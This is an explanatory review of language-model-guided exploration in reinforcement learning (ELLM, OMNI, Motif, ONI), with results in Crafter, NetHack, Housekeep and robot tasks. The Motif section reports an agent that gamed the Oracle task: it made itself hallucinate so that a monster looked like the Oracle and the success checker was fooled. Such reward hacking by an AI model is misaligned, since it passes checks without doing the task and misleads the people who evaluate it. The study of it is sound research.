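# Human-interest priors in language-model-guided exploration: what they add and what they rule out

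## Exploring without a given goal, and why novelty is not enough

A human-interest prior is a built-in preference, taken from a model trained on human text or images, for goals that people would find sensible or interesting. Since 2023, researchers have given such priors to learning programs that explore a game or a simulated room before anyone has set them a task. In ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) suggests goals, and the learner earns a reward for reaching them. In OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), a language model picks out the tasks worth practising. Both designs deliberately steer exploration towards typical human goals. Whether that is wise depends partly on how well programs explore without such a prior.

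### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward grows. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, discount rewards that come later, so that the total is

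$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots,$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ a fixed number no greater than 1. Ordinarily an engineer writes the reward function, the rule that sets each reward, and in doing so defines the task.

Trial and error needs an occasional success to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, treat the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five moves, so it shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Their toy version is a cliff path of $N$ steps, where one of the two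 actions at each step sends the agent over the edge. Random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to get across, which is about a thousand when $N$ is 10 and a million when $N$ is 20.

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard agent of the time, which mixed its learned moves with random ones, still scored zero after 200 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports scores on the game well above the human world record of 1.2 million. But in any task that requires a long chain of correct actions and gives no reward along the way, the chance of succeeding through random moves still falls exponentially with the length of the chain.

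### Novelty as a reward

One response is to give the agent an intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself rather than receiving from the task. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) write the combined reward as $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ comes from the environment and $i_t$ from the agent. The most common kind of intrinsic reward is a novelty reward, which the agent gets for reaching states or outcomes unlike those it has met before. In a small environment, the agent can count its visits and set $i_t = 1/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$, where $n_t(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far.

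Counting fails when the agent sees images, because the same image rarely appears twice. Burda and colleagues therefore use two neural networks. One has random, frozen weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce that list. Its error is larger on screens unlike those it was trained on, and the agent receives this error as its reward. Agents trained on this reward, without the game's own points, consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

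Much the same team tested curiosity more broadly in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents in 54 environments with no outside reward, only a reward for errors in predicting what happens next. One version scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, though in a few games the curious agent did worse. They suggest that curiosity works in games because designers place new sights along the path of play, so an agent that seeks novelty also makes progress. That explanation gives less reason to expect the same result in environments that nobody designed this way.

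Outside such designed worlds, the standard worry is the noisy television. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching a screen of static, because no amount of watching makes the next picture predictable. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which still uses the problem as its test, calculates the error for a grid-world location that shows 200 random bits on every visit. The best forecast for each bit is one half, so the error settles at $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$, and further training does not reduce it.

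In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment directly. They put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still got to the goal consistently when given enough time. The television therefore hindered exploration, but it did not always trap agents permanently as in the thought experiment.

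An early fix was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, whatever the size of that error, since the error on static does not fall. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, the same year he first proposed rewarding the error itself. Other fixes change what the agent has to predict, but they can be incomplete. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a novelty measure that ignores a television flipping among a few preset pictures may still trap an agent in front of one that always shows new pictures.

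### Learnable and still dull

Schmidhuber's idea has a counterpart for tasks. It suits a goal-conditioned agent, one whose policy takes a goal as an input along with the state, so that a single agent can practise many goals. A goal in this sense, for Colas and colleagues, is a compact description paired with a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. Learning progress is how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, estimate it from two running averages of the success rate, one quick to respond and one slow:

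$$LP = |p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}|.$$

Mastered tasks show no learning progress because the two averages agree. The same is true of hopeless tasks, where both averages are zero, and of guessing coin tosses, where the success rate stays at one half. Taking the absolute value of the difference brings back tasks that the agent is starting to forget. In a Minecraft test with 107 items to obtain, an agent that chose its practice by learning progress, with a bonus for items it could not yet get reliably, obtained 82. An agent that practiced all the items evenly, without the bonus, obtained 17.

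An agent rewarded for learning progress loses interest in static, but it can still get stuck on trivial tasks. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware forever. Each arrangement is slightly new and within reach, the agent gets better at it with practice, and there is always another to try. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) make the same point about furniture in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced ELLM. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, describe a robot that hits a desk at various speeds when it could be opening the drawer. The agent cannot tell from its own record that any of this is a waste of time. People judge it to be dull, and their judgment is a good guide only if the later tasks are of a kind people care about.

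The problem is worst in open-ended learning, which is meant to keep producing new skills or artefacts without a final goal. Researchers have not agreed on what the term means. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) found that very few papers with "open-ended learning" in the title try to define it. They require, at minimum, that the process keeps producing, from time to time and without limit, things an observer considers novel. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) adds that the sequence must be learnable, meaning that past artefacts help the observer predict later ones, but a series of silverware rearrangements could plausibly meet both conditions.

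Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, put the objection in general form: an agent can turn out novel and learnable behaviour without end and get no better at anything. They count useful information instead. For an expected reward of $\rho$, they define

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A),$$

the least information about the unknown environment $\theta$ that an action $A$ must carry to earn that much on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. A row of ten levers with unknown payouts fails, since $\log 10$ units of information are enough to single out any lever. The definition is sharper than its predecessors, but it starts from a reward, and an agent with no task does not have one from outside.

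### Where a language model's judgement can act

A language model can provide a judgement of what is worthwhile without anyone having to write it as a formula. People write about what they find useful, boring or dangerous, and a model trained on their writing absorbs some of that. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that finds a key for the first time. The agent can learn that keys open locked doors only by trying, whereas a person already knows. People rely heavily on this kind of knowledge. Du and colleagues cite work in which human players explored a video game much less effectively once such familiar meanings were removed from it.

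A language model's judgement of what is interesting can be used to propose goals, filter tasks, score states or write new environments. ELLM has the model propose goals from a description of what is around the agent. The agent gets no reward for reaching a goal the model never suggests, though it may still reach one by chance. OMNI filters a pool of tasks by reducing practice on those the model marks as boring.

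To score states, Klissarov and colleagues used NetHack, a dungeon game that prints a short message on 10 to 20% of its screens. They gave a language model pairs of these messages and recorded which one it preferred. From the choices they trained a reward function $r_\phi$, fitting the probability that the model prefers observation $a$ to observation $b$ as

$$P_\phi[a \succ b] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)} + e^{r_\phi(b)}}.$$

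After that, the agent plays for the learned reward and no longer needs the language model. Agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Sancaktar and colleagues do the same with pairs of images, so the environment does not have to supply captions. A state with a low learned reward stays reachable, but the agent has less reason to go there.

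A language model has the most influence over exploration when it writes the environment, because the agent can then attempt only the tasks the model writes. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the model describes a new task in words, then turns the description into program code for the simulated world, the reward and the condition that ends an attempt. The model then compares the task with the most similar ones in a growing archive of past tasks, and the system discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.

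### The Crafter game

Several experiments on these methods use Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Hafner (2021) designed it for research and introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode generates a new map of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only a small area around itself and has 17 actions. It must eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons, and it can gather materials and make tools.

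Hafner chose 22 achievements as meaningful milestones. Many of them form a tree of prerequisites, which *SmartPlay* (2023) puts at seven levels deep. For example, a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. The furnace requires stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires a table and more wood. The game gives one point the first time the agent unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus or minus a tenth of a point for health gained or lost. Experimenters can also switch the reward off and see which achievements the agent unlocks without it.

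The benchmark score is a geometric mean of the 22 success rates, so raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% counts for more than raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%. In Hafner's tests, two novelty-driven agents scored 2.0% and 2.1% after a million steps without rewards, compared with 1.6% for random play and 50.5% for human experts. The agent with the random-network reward did learn some things, such as drinking water, which it did in 52% of episodes, against 9% for random play, but neither novelty-driven agent ever collected iron.

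Later researchers changed the rules to suit their questions, so their results are hard to compare. Du and colleagues added mostly nonsensical actions, such as eating a zombie, to see whether a language model would steer the agent away from them. Zhang and colleagues removed the need to survive and kept 15 of the 22 achievements.

### What should steer the search

One view is that human interest should guide exploration, because there are endless things to learn, most of them are useless to anyone, and human writing already records a great deal about which ones are worth learning. Du et al. and Zhang et al. build on this view, and expect a good prior to exclude mainly the useless ones.

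A rival view is that the learner's own experience should guide exploration, either through learning progress or through novelty search, which favours behaviour unlike anything found before. Only that experience shows what this particular agent can learn next, and people are poor at predicting which odd skills will matter later.

A third position is that human interest may start the search but must be correctable by what the agent finds. Sancaktar and colleagues partly adopt this approach. Their agent goes to states that the model's preferences mark as interesting and, once there, gives more weight to its own uncertainty and tries something new.

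## The case for rewarding goals a person would find sensible

Du and colleagues give the plainest defence of a human-interest prior. They argue that most novelty in a large environment is useless, and that a language model can pick out likely exceptions without an engineer listing them by hand.

Practising self-chosen goals prepares an agent for a later task only if the intrinsic reward is easier to earn than the task's reward, and if behaviour that earns the first also tends to earn the second. Du and colleagues expect sensible goals to meet both conditions more often than merely novel ones. This is plausible for tasks that people are likely to set, but the argument doesn't apply to tasks that nobody would think of setting.

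"Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models" lists three requirements for the goals. They should be diverse, so that one of them is more likely to resemble the later task. They should be sensible, so that the agent chops a tree rather than drinking it, and drinks water rather than walking into lava. They should also fit the situation, so that chopping a tree is a goal only when a tree is in view.

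To reward only sensible goals, a language model must judge both whether a goal is possible and whether people would want the agent to pursue it. Drinking a tree is impossible, while walking into lava is possible but undesirable, and an agent rewarded for novelty would still earn a reward the first time it did so. If the model mistakenly rewards an impossible goal, the agent only loses time, because it can never collect the reward. A mistake about what people want can be more serious, because the agent can learn the unwanted behaviour.

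### From suggestion to reward

ELLM repeats the same cycle at every time step. In Crafter, a short program called a state captioner first describes the kinds of object in view, the items the agent is carrying, and any need such as hunger. Du and colleagues' prompt combines this description with the verbs the agent can use and two worked examples, then asks what to do. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, returns a list of goals such as "eat plant" and "chop tree". ELLM then removes any goal the agent has already reached in the current episode.

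Next the agent acts, and a transition captioner describes what it has just done, again in a few words. A smaller language model, Sentence-BERT, turns this caption and each remaining goal into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. ELLM compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For a caption $c$, a goal $g$ and the encoder $E$,

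$$\Delta(c, g) = \frac{E(c) \cdot E(g)}{\|E(c)\|\,\|E(g)\|}.$$

The agent's reward depends on whichever of the $k$ remaining goals comes closest to the caption, and on a threshold $T$:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta(c, g_i) & \text{if } \max_i \Delta(c, g_i) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This example uses invented numbers and vectors of length 1 with two entries instead of several hundred. The model suggests "chop tree", "fight cow" and "drink water", but ELLM drops "chop tree" because the agent has already done it in this episode. The agent hits the cow, and the caption is "attack cow". Suppose the vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for the caption, (0.6, 0.8) for "fight cow" and (1, 0) for "drink water". The caption's similarity to "fight cow" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to "drink water" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent gets a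 reward of 0.96. If it hits the cow again, it gets nothing, because ELLM has now dropped "fight cow" too. With a threshold of 0.7, the second hit would get a reward of 0.8 for "drink water".

Removing goals already reached turned out to be essential. When Du and colleagues left that step out, the agents learned to repeat a few easy goals. So ELLM still rewards novelty, but only among the goals that the model proposes.

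The version just described is open-ended, because the model can write any goal. In the yes/no version, the experimenters supply the possible goals and ask the model about each one. ELLM accepts a goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". This version suits environments with many goals that a program can nevertheless list. Its answers are also easy to store and reuse, which matters because model calls are slow. Du and colleagues estimated that, without stored answers, model calls would add 27 hours to a run of five million steps and cost thousands of dollars.

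### What the agents learned in Crafter

Du and colleagues added nonsensical actions to Crafter by replacing its all-purpose "do" command with combinations of verbs and nouns, for a total of 260 actions. They also made enemies easier to kill and made tables require fewer materials, though the methods ranked in the same order without these two changes. The agents trained without any reward from the game. ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, while agents trained to seek novelty averaged fewer than 3. An oracle that drew its goals from a hand-made list of sensible ones unlocked 9.

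One of the novelty agents earned a reward for each combination of verb and noun, once per episode, as long as it was facing the right object, so it could earn as much for drinking from a tree as for chopping it. Like ELLM, it had goals in words and a rule against repeats, but it had no way to tell the sensible goals from the rest, and it did about half as well as ELLM. The experimenters had added most of the nonsensical goals themselves, so the gap shows how much a prior helps when there are many such goals to rule out.

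Du and colleagues also sorted the goals by quality, both for the main prompt and for a second prompt that gave written instructions and only two example goals.

| Kind of goal | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
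| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

With the main prompt, about a third of the rewards went to goals that make no sense, such as attacking a plant, though only a sixth of the suggestions were of that kind. The share is higher among rewards because the game filters out most of the suggestions that are impossible, but not those that are possible and not worthwhile. An agent cannot drink when there is no water, so it never collects a reward for that goal, but it can hit a plant.

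With the second prompt, fewer than half of the rewarded goals were good, yet the agents did as well in training as before. This makes the result harder to interpret, because it means the quality of each suggestion cannot matter very much. Perhaps even a poor short list of things to try is a large improvement on 260 actions. The main prompt also helped the model, since its worked examples contained six of the ten good actions that earned the agents rewards.

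Du and colleagues then tested the trained agents on seven further tasks, such as making a wood sword or planting two saplings in a row. Continuing to train the same network worked badly for every method, because the agents soon forgot what they had learned. Training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of the new agent's exploratory moves worked better. Results varied a lot from run to run, but ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

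All this relied on captions taken directly from the game's internal state. To test ELLM without them, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Its wording was looser, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5, and agents began to earn rewards for the wrong goals, much as in the worked example. Agents often earned the reward for chopping grass when they chopped a tree, but never when they actually chopped grass, because people had described the resulting sapling rather than the chopping. ELLM's performance fell but remained fairly good.

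### Tidying a simulated house

Housekeep, the other test environment, is a simulated home in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong. Its designers asked people where each object should go and used their answers to define the correct places. Du and colleagues chose four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The robot could move, turn, look up or down, and pick up or put down objects. Du and colleagues used the yes/no version of ELLM, asking an InstructGPT model from OpenAI whether each object belonged in each possible place.

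The model correctly rejected between 87.6% and 94.0% of wrong places. It was less reliable at recognising right ones, accepting 85.7% and 87.5% of them in the first two rooms, 66.7% in the fourth, and only 50% in the third, where the objects included a helmet, a golf ball and an electric heater. Each object has only a few right places, so rejecting even one is a serious loss.

Before any training on the real task, ELLM agents put more objects in the right place than agents trained on novelty in three of the four Housekeep rooms. The advantage was largest in the two rooms where the model's answers were most accurate. This is better evidence that good suggestions matter than anything in the Crafter results, although there were only four rooms, and Du and colleagues say they picked Housekeep because sensible exploration should help there. Some of the model's mistakes, such as putting a vase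 on the living room table, were only disagreements with the answer key, because the test counts agreement with people as success.

### The limits Du and colleagues gave, and later work on Crafter

Du and colleagues expect the method to help less where there are few goals to choose from, where common sense is irrelevant, or where words cannot describe the skill, as in delicate manual work. The method needs captions, and its results depend on the wording of the prompt. They also warn that social biases in the language model could affect the rewards.

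The most serious limit Du and colleagues name is that the model leaves out some goals. Codex's suggestions never included making a wood pickaxe, the tool for mining stone. Du and colleagues attribute such omissions to missing knowledge of the game, and say the omissions can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. They propose adding a novelty reward, giving the model a record of what the agent has achieved so far, putting facts about the environment into the prompt, or training the model further on the task. Researchers have since tried several of these remedies.

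Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing facts in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model read the paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's source code, then draw up a graph of which goals depend on which others. A second model used the graph to propose plans, and further model calls criticised and revised them. After a million steps, their agent had a Crafter score of 17.6%. Without the information about the game, it scored 13.1%, between the 11.3% and 14.9% of two agents that used no language model. In this experiment, general knowledge added little until the researchers combined it with the rules of the game. Fan and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that detailed rules are often unavailable for a new environment.

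Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, using DeepSeek-V3, a much newer model, and a faster version of Crafter. As in Fan and colleagues' work, the agents also received the game's own reward. After five million steps, ELLM scored 28.4%, compared with 24.8% for the same kind of learner without a language model. The difference is small relative to the 5.7-point standard deviation of the plain learner's results. ELLM was also far slower, running at about 90 steps a second compared with 13,500, even though it consulted the language model only once every 200 steps.

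Qi and colleagues reduced the number of model calls by having a model write a program that chooses the goals. This raised the score to 33.8%. They also added a mask that blocked actions the model labeled irrelevant to the current goals. The mask tightened during the first part of training, then loosened, and was off for the last fifth. After ten million steps, this agent scored 43.9%. Keeping the mask strict throughout helped early on but held the agent back later, and it ended at 38.5%, slightly below the 40.0% of an agent with no mask.

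The evidence for adding a novelty reward is weaker. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) combined a novelty reward with a language model's ratings of how useful each state was, but it ran each condition only three times, and one run in each condition failed.

The figures of 6, 3 and 9 achievements are therefore of historical interest. They come from an altered game and from language models that are now several generations old. The later scores use a different measure, and most are evidence on a different question because the agents earn the game's own reward and so already have a task.

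### Learning the reward from preferences

ELLM calls its language model again whenever the situation changes, and this becomes impractical in a game as large as NetHack, where training takes billions of steps. Motif avoids the problem, since the agent plays for a reward function $r_\phi$ that Klissarov and colleagues fitted beforehand to the model's preferences between game messages. The agent does not receive the output of that function directly. For a message $m$, it gets

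$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^\beta & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes weak preferences, which are often noise. The count does the job of ELLM's list of goals already reached, but more gradually: if $\beta$ is 1, a message earns a quarter as much at a count of four as at a count of one.

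Motif has a language model judge events instead of using explicit goals, and the model's judgements can reflect what an event is likely to lead to. "The door opens" was among the messages it rated highest, although an open door is worth nothing in itself. A reward for opening doors saves the agent from discovering, over thousands of steps, that doors lead to new rooms. Agents trained only on these preferences stayed alive longer and killed more monsters than score-trained agents, which hurried down into the dungeon before they were strong enough. The preference-trained agents were also less likely to kill their own pet.

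The same experiments produced a failure on a task that rewards the agent for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No learning agent had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task's own, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then stayed peacefully next to a monster until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as a success. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never learned to do this.

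Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition: two rewards that each lead to reasonable behaviour may not do so when added together. Survival skills are sensible, but here they gave the agent time to exploit a flaw in the task. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle as intended. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the hallucinating agent in a collection of 26 surprises from machine learning. They argue that models trained on internet-scale data have not eliminated the tendency to exploit flawed rewards and can make it worse.

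Motif has another weakness as a method for exploring without a task. The messages it compared came from an agent trained for a billion steps on the game's score. Someone with no score to train on could not have collected them that way.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement with a system called ONI. The agent starts playing at once and sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine. The model labels them helpful or unhelpful as the game continues. In the simplest version, ONI stores the labels in a table and rewards the agent when a message marked helpful comes up again. Another version trains a classifier on the labels, so it can also judge messages the language model has not yet seen. A third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does.

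A run of two billion steps took about 20 hours, during which the language model labelled some 810,000 messages, at most 0.04% of what the agent observed. With these few labels, the version with the classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, and with no outside reward it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. The simple table did nearly as well, probably because the early game repeats the same few messages. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, only the table failed.

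Zheng and colleagues also compared ONI with a simplified version of ELLM that matched goals to messages by adding up the meanings of the individual words. It came close to Motif and ONI on the main tasks, so reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon evidently does not require subtle judgments about messages. It failed when given two opposite goals, to collect gold but not kill monsters, and to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two sentences contain nearly the same words, and the resulting agents behaved almost identically. ONI, given the same goals, produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that fought.

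A language model can also play NetHack itself. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models without training them on the game. On a scale of progress based on human games, the models averaged 0.69% when they chose one basic move at a time and 1.98% when they could use 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. GPT-5, the strongest model tested though no longer a leading one, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% without them. Knowing what is sensible in NetHack was thus far from enough to be able to do it. Cupiał and colleagues wrote the skills, so the skills also reflect a human view of what is worth doing, but through the available actions rather than the reward.

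### Letting a robot correct the plan

Knowing what to do is even further from being able to do it for robots, and Du and colleagues had expected language to help little with fine movements. In *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model for planning and reinforcement learning for the movements themselves. Unlike ELLM, their method, LLM-TALE, starts with a task given by a person, such as putting a box in a cupboard. Before training begins, GPT-4o breaks the task into steps and lists different ways to carry out each one. For example, the robot might take the box from the top or the side, and put it down upright or flat.

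The robot learns from experience which option to choose. It estimates the value $V(s, g_i)$ of pursuing option $g_i$ from its present state $s$, and selects the option with probability

$$p(i) \propto e^{\beta V(s, g_i)}\, c_i.$$

The factor $c_i$ stands for uncertainty and shrinks, down to a fixed minimum, each time the robot tries the option. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $\beta$ is 1, the side grasp has a value of 2 and the top grasp has a value of 1. If both are equally uncertain, the robot chooses the side grasp $e \approx 2.7$ times as often. If $c$ has fallen to 0.5 for the side grasp but is still 1 for the top grasp, the ratio drops to about 1.4, so the robot chooses the less-tried top grasp more often than before.

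The robot also learns how to move. A simple controller steers the gripper in a straight line towards the chosen position, and the learned policy corrects every movement. In the cupboard task, the robot had to avoid tilting the open box. Luijkx and colleagues left this rule out of the prompt and enforced it only through the reward. After about 50,000 steps of simulated training, the robot favoured the side grasp and the upright position. On a real robot arm, the trained policy succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. Without the learned corrections, the language model's plan failed every time because the arm hit the cupboard.

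So far the method works only with simple shapes such as boxes and drawer handles, and it requires the position of each object. The robot can learn from experience to override the model's suggestions, which ELLM does not allow. But it still chooses among the grasps and positions that the model listed, and the learned correction only adjusts the movement towards them, so the method protects against bad suggestions much better than against missing ones.

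## The case for training on tasks a person would find interesting

ELLM rewards an agent for reaching goals that make sense in its present surroundings. OMNI instead uses a language model to decide what the agent should practise next, given what it can already do. Zhang and colleagues regard how to decide this as the central unsolved problem of open-ended learning, and they doubt that any formula will solve it.

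Zhang and colleagues start with the many attempts to turn interest into a number. Researchers have rewarded programs for novelty, diversity, prediction error and learning progress, and each time the programs learned to score well without doing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues treat these failures as cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

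People often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote of obscenity in 1964 that he knew it when he saw it. Children at play pick up skills they will need years later, and scientists follow hunches before anyone knows what they will be useful for. Zhang and colleagues therefore give "interesting" only a rough meaning, worth learning and sufficiently new, and use a language model to judge which tasks qualify, relying on what it has learned from human writing.

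### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI gives each task in a pool a weight and samples practice tasks in proportion to those weights. Each weight combines the agent's learning progress on the task with a language model's judgment of whether the task is interesting.

To measure learning progress, the system tests the agent on all the tasks at regular intervals. If the agent succeeds at a rate $t$ and random play succeeds at a rate $t_{\text{rdn}}$, OMNI first computes

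$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t - t_{\text{rdn}}}{1 - t_{\text{rdn}}},$$

which is 0 for an agent no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It then updates two running averages:

$$p_{\text{recent}} \leftarrow 0.1\, t_{\text{norm}} + 0.9\, p_{\text{recent}}, \qquad p_{\text{gradual}} \leftarrow 0.1\, p_{\text{recent}} + 0.9\, p_{\text{gradual}}.$$

The gradual average follows the recent one, so it lags behind whenever the agent is improving or forgetting. Like Kanitscheider and colleagues, whose method it extends, OMNI passes both averages through a curve before comparing them:

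$$f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1(1 - 2p)}, \qquad LP = |f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})|.$$

The curve is steep near 0 and almost flat near 1. The learning progress is 0.19 if the two averages are 20% and 10%, but only 0.015 if they are 90% and 80%. This directs practice to tasks the agent has just begun to manage, where it has the most to gain from further success.

OMNI added the comparison with random play, which corrects a side effect of the curve. Suppose that random play completes a task half the time, and the agent has improved from 50% to 60%. Applied to these raw success rates, the curve gives a difference of only 0.03, so the task would get little practice. The correction rescales the improvement to a rise from 0 to 0.2, for which the curve gives a difference of 0.69. (These figures ignore the lag in the averages.) In a shorter test in Crafter, agents learned more tasks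 with the correction than without it.

OMNI rescales the learning progress of all tasks so that those with the most progress get the largest weights. It then multiplies a task's weight by 0.001 if the language model labels the task boring. Boring tasks stay in the pool, but the agent seldom practises them.

In OMNI, the language model judges tasks relative to one another. OMNI ranks the tasks by the agent's success rate and puts the top one in a set of interesting tasks. It then asks the model which remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can do those in the set, and puts these aside. It adds the remaining task with the highest success rate, asks again, and repeats this until every task is sorted. In Crafter, for example, "collect wood" might go in first. The model then marks collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring, and "place table" goes in next. In practice, therefore,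 the model mostly judges whether a task repeats something easier, which is a narrower question than whether the task is worth doing.

### What the prompt tells the model

For Crafter, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The prompt asks the model to act as a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible. It lists the tasks the player does well, followed by the tasks to judge. The model answers true or false for each task it judges.

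The prompt also contains three worked examples. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting and making a stone sword as interesting. The boring tasks in the main experiment were numerical repeats of the same kind, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, so the prompt already contained the rule for identifying them.

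In a second environment, BabyAI, the newer GPT-4 received a more explicit prompt. It specifies tasks that are novel, diverse, worth learning and different from what the agent can do. Its worked examples include the explanation that recombining mastered tasks is not interesting. A third environment, a simulated kitchen, was the only one in which the model got no examples.

### Crafter, BabyAI and the kitchen

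In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring repeats and 1,023 impossible tasks. In BabyAI, an agent in a grid of four small rooms follows written instructions such as "go to some object, then open some door". Sequences of up to five instructions made 1,364 tasks.

The kitchen is in AI2-THOR, a nearly photo-realistic simulator for robots, and has no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 reads what the agent can and cannot yet do, proposes three tasks at a time, and writes code that checks whether the agent has completed them.

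Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with agents that practised tasks chosen evenly at random, and with agents that used learning progress alone. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen. These are the medians of ten runs:

| Tasks learned | Even choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
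| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, most of the improvement over choosing tasks evenly came from learning progress, which needs no language model. Adding the model still raised the average success rate on the 15 interesting tasks from 52% to 78%. A smaller test with Crafter's hunger and monsters restored produced the same ranking of methods. In BabyAI, the number of learned tasks doubled, but only to 8 out of 1,364.

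The gap is widest in the kitchen, but this is also the hardest case to interpret. The agents without OMNI practised random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up some bread. OMNI prompted GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, and GPT-4 could suggest something as simple as finding the coffee machine. The result is good evidence that a language model can invent tasks of a suitable difficulty, but it does not show how much the model's judgment of what is interesting added.

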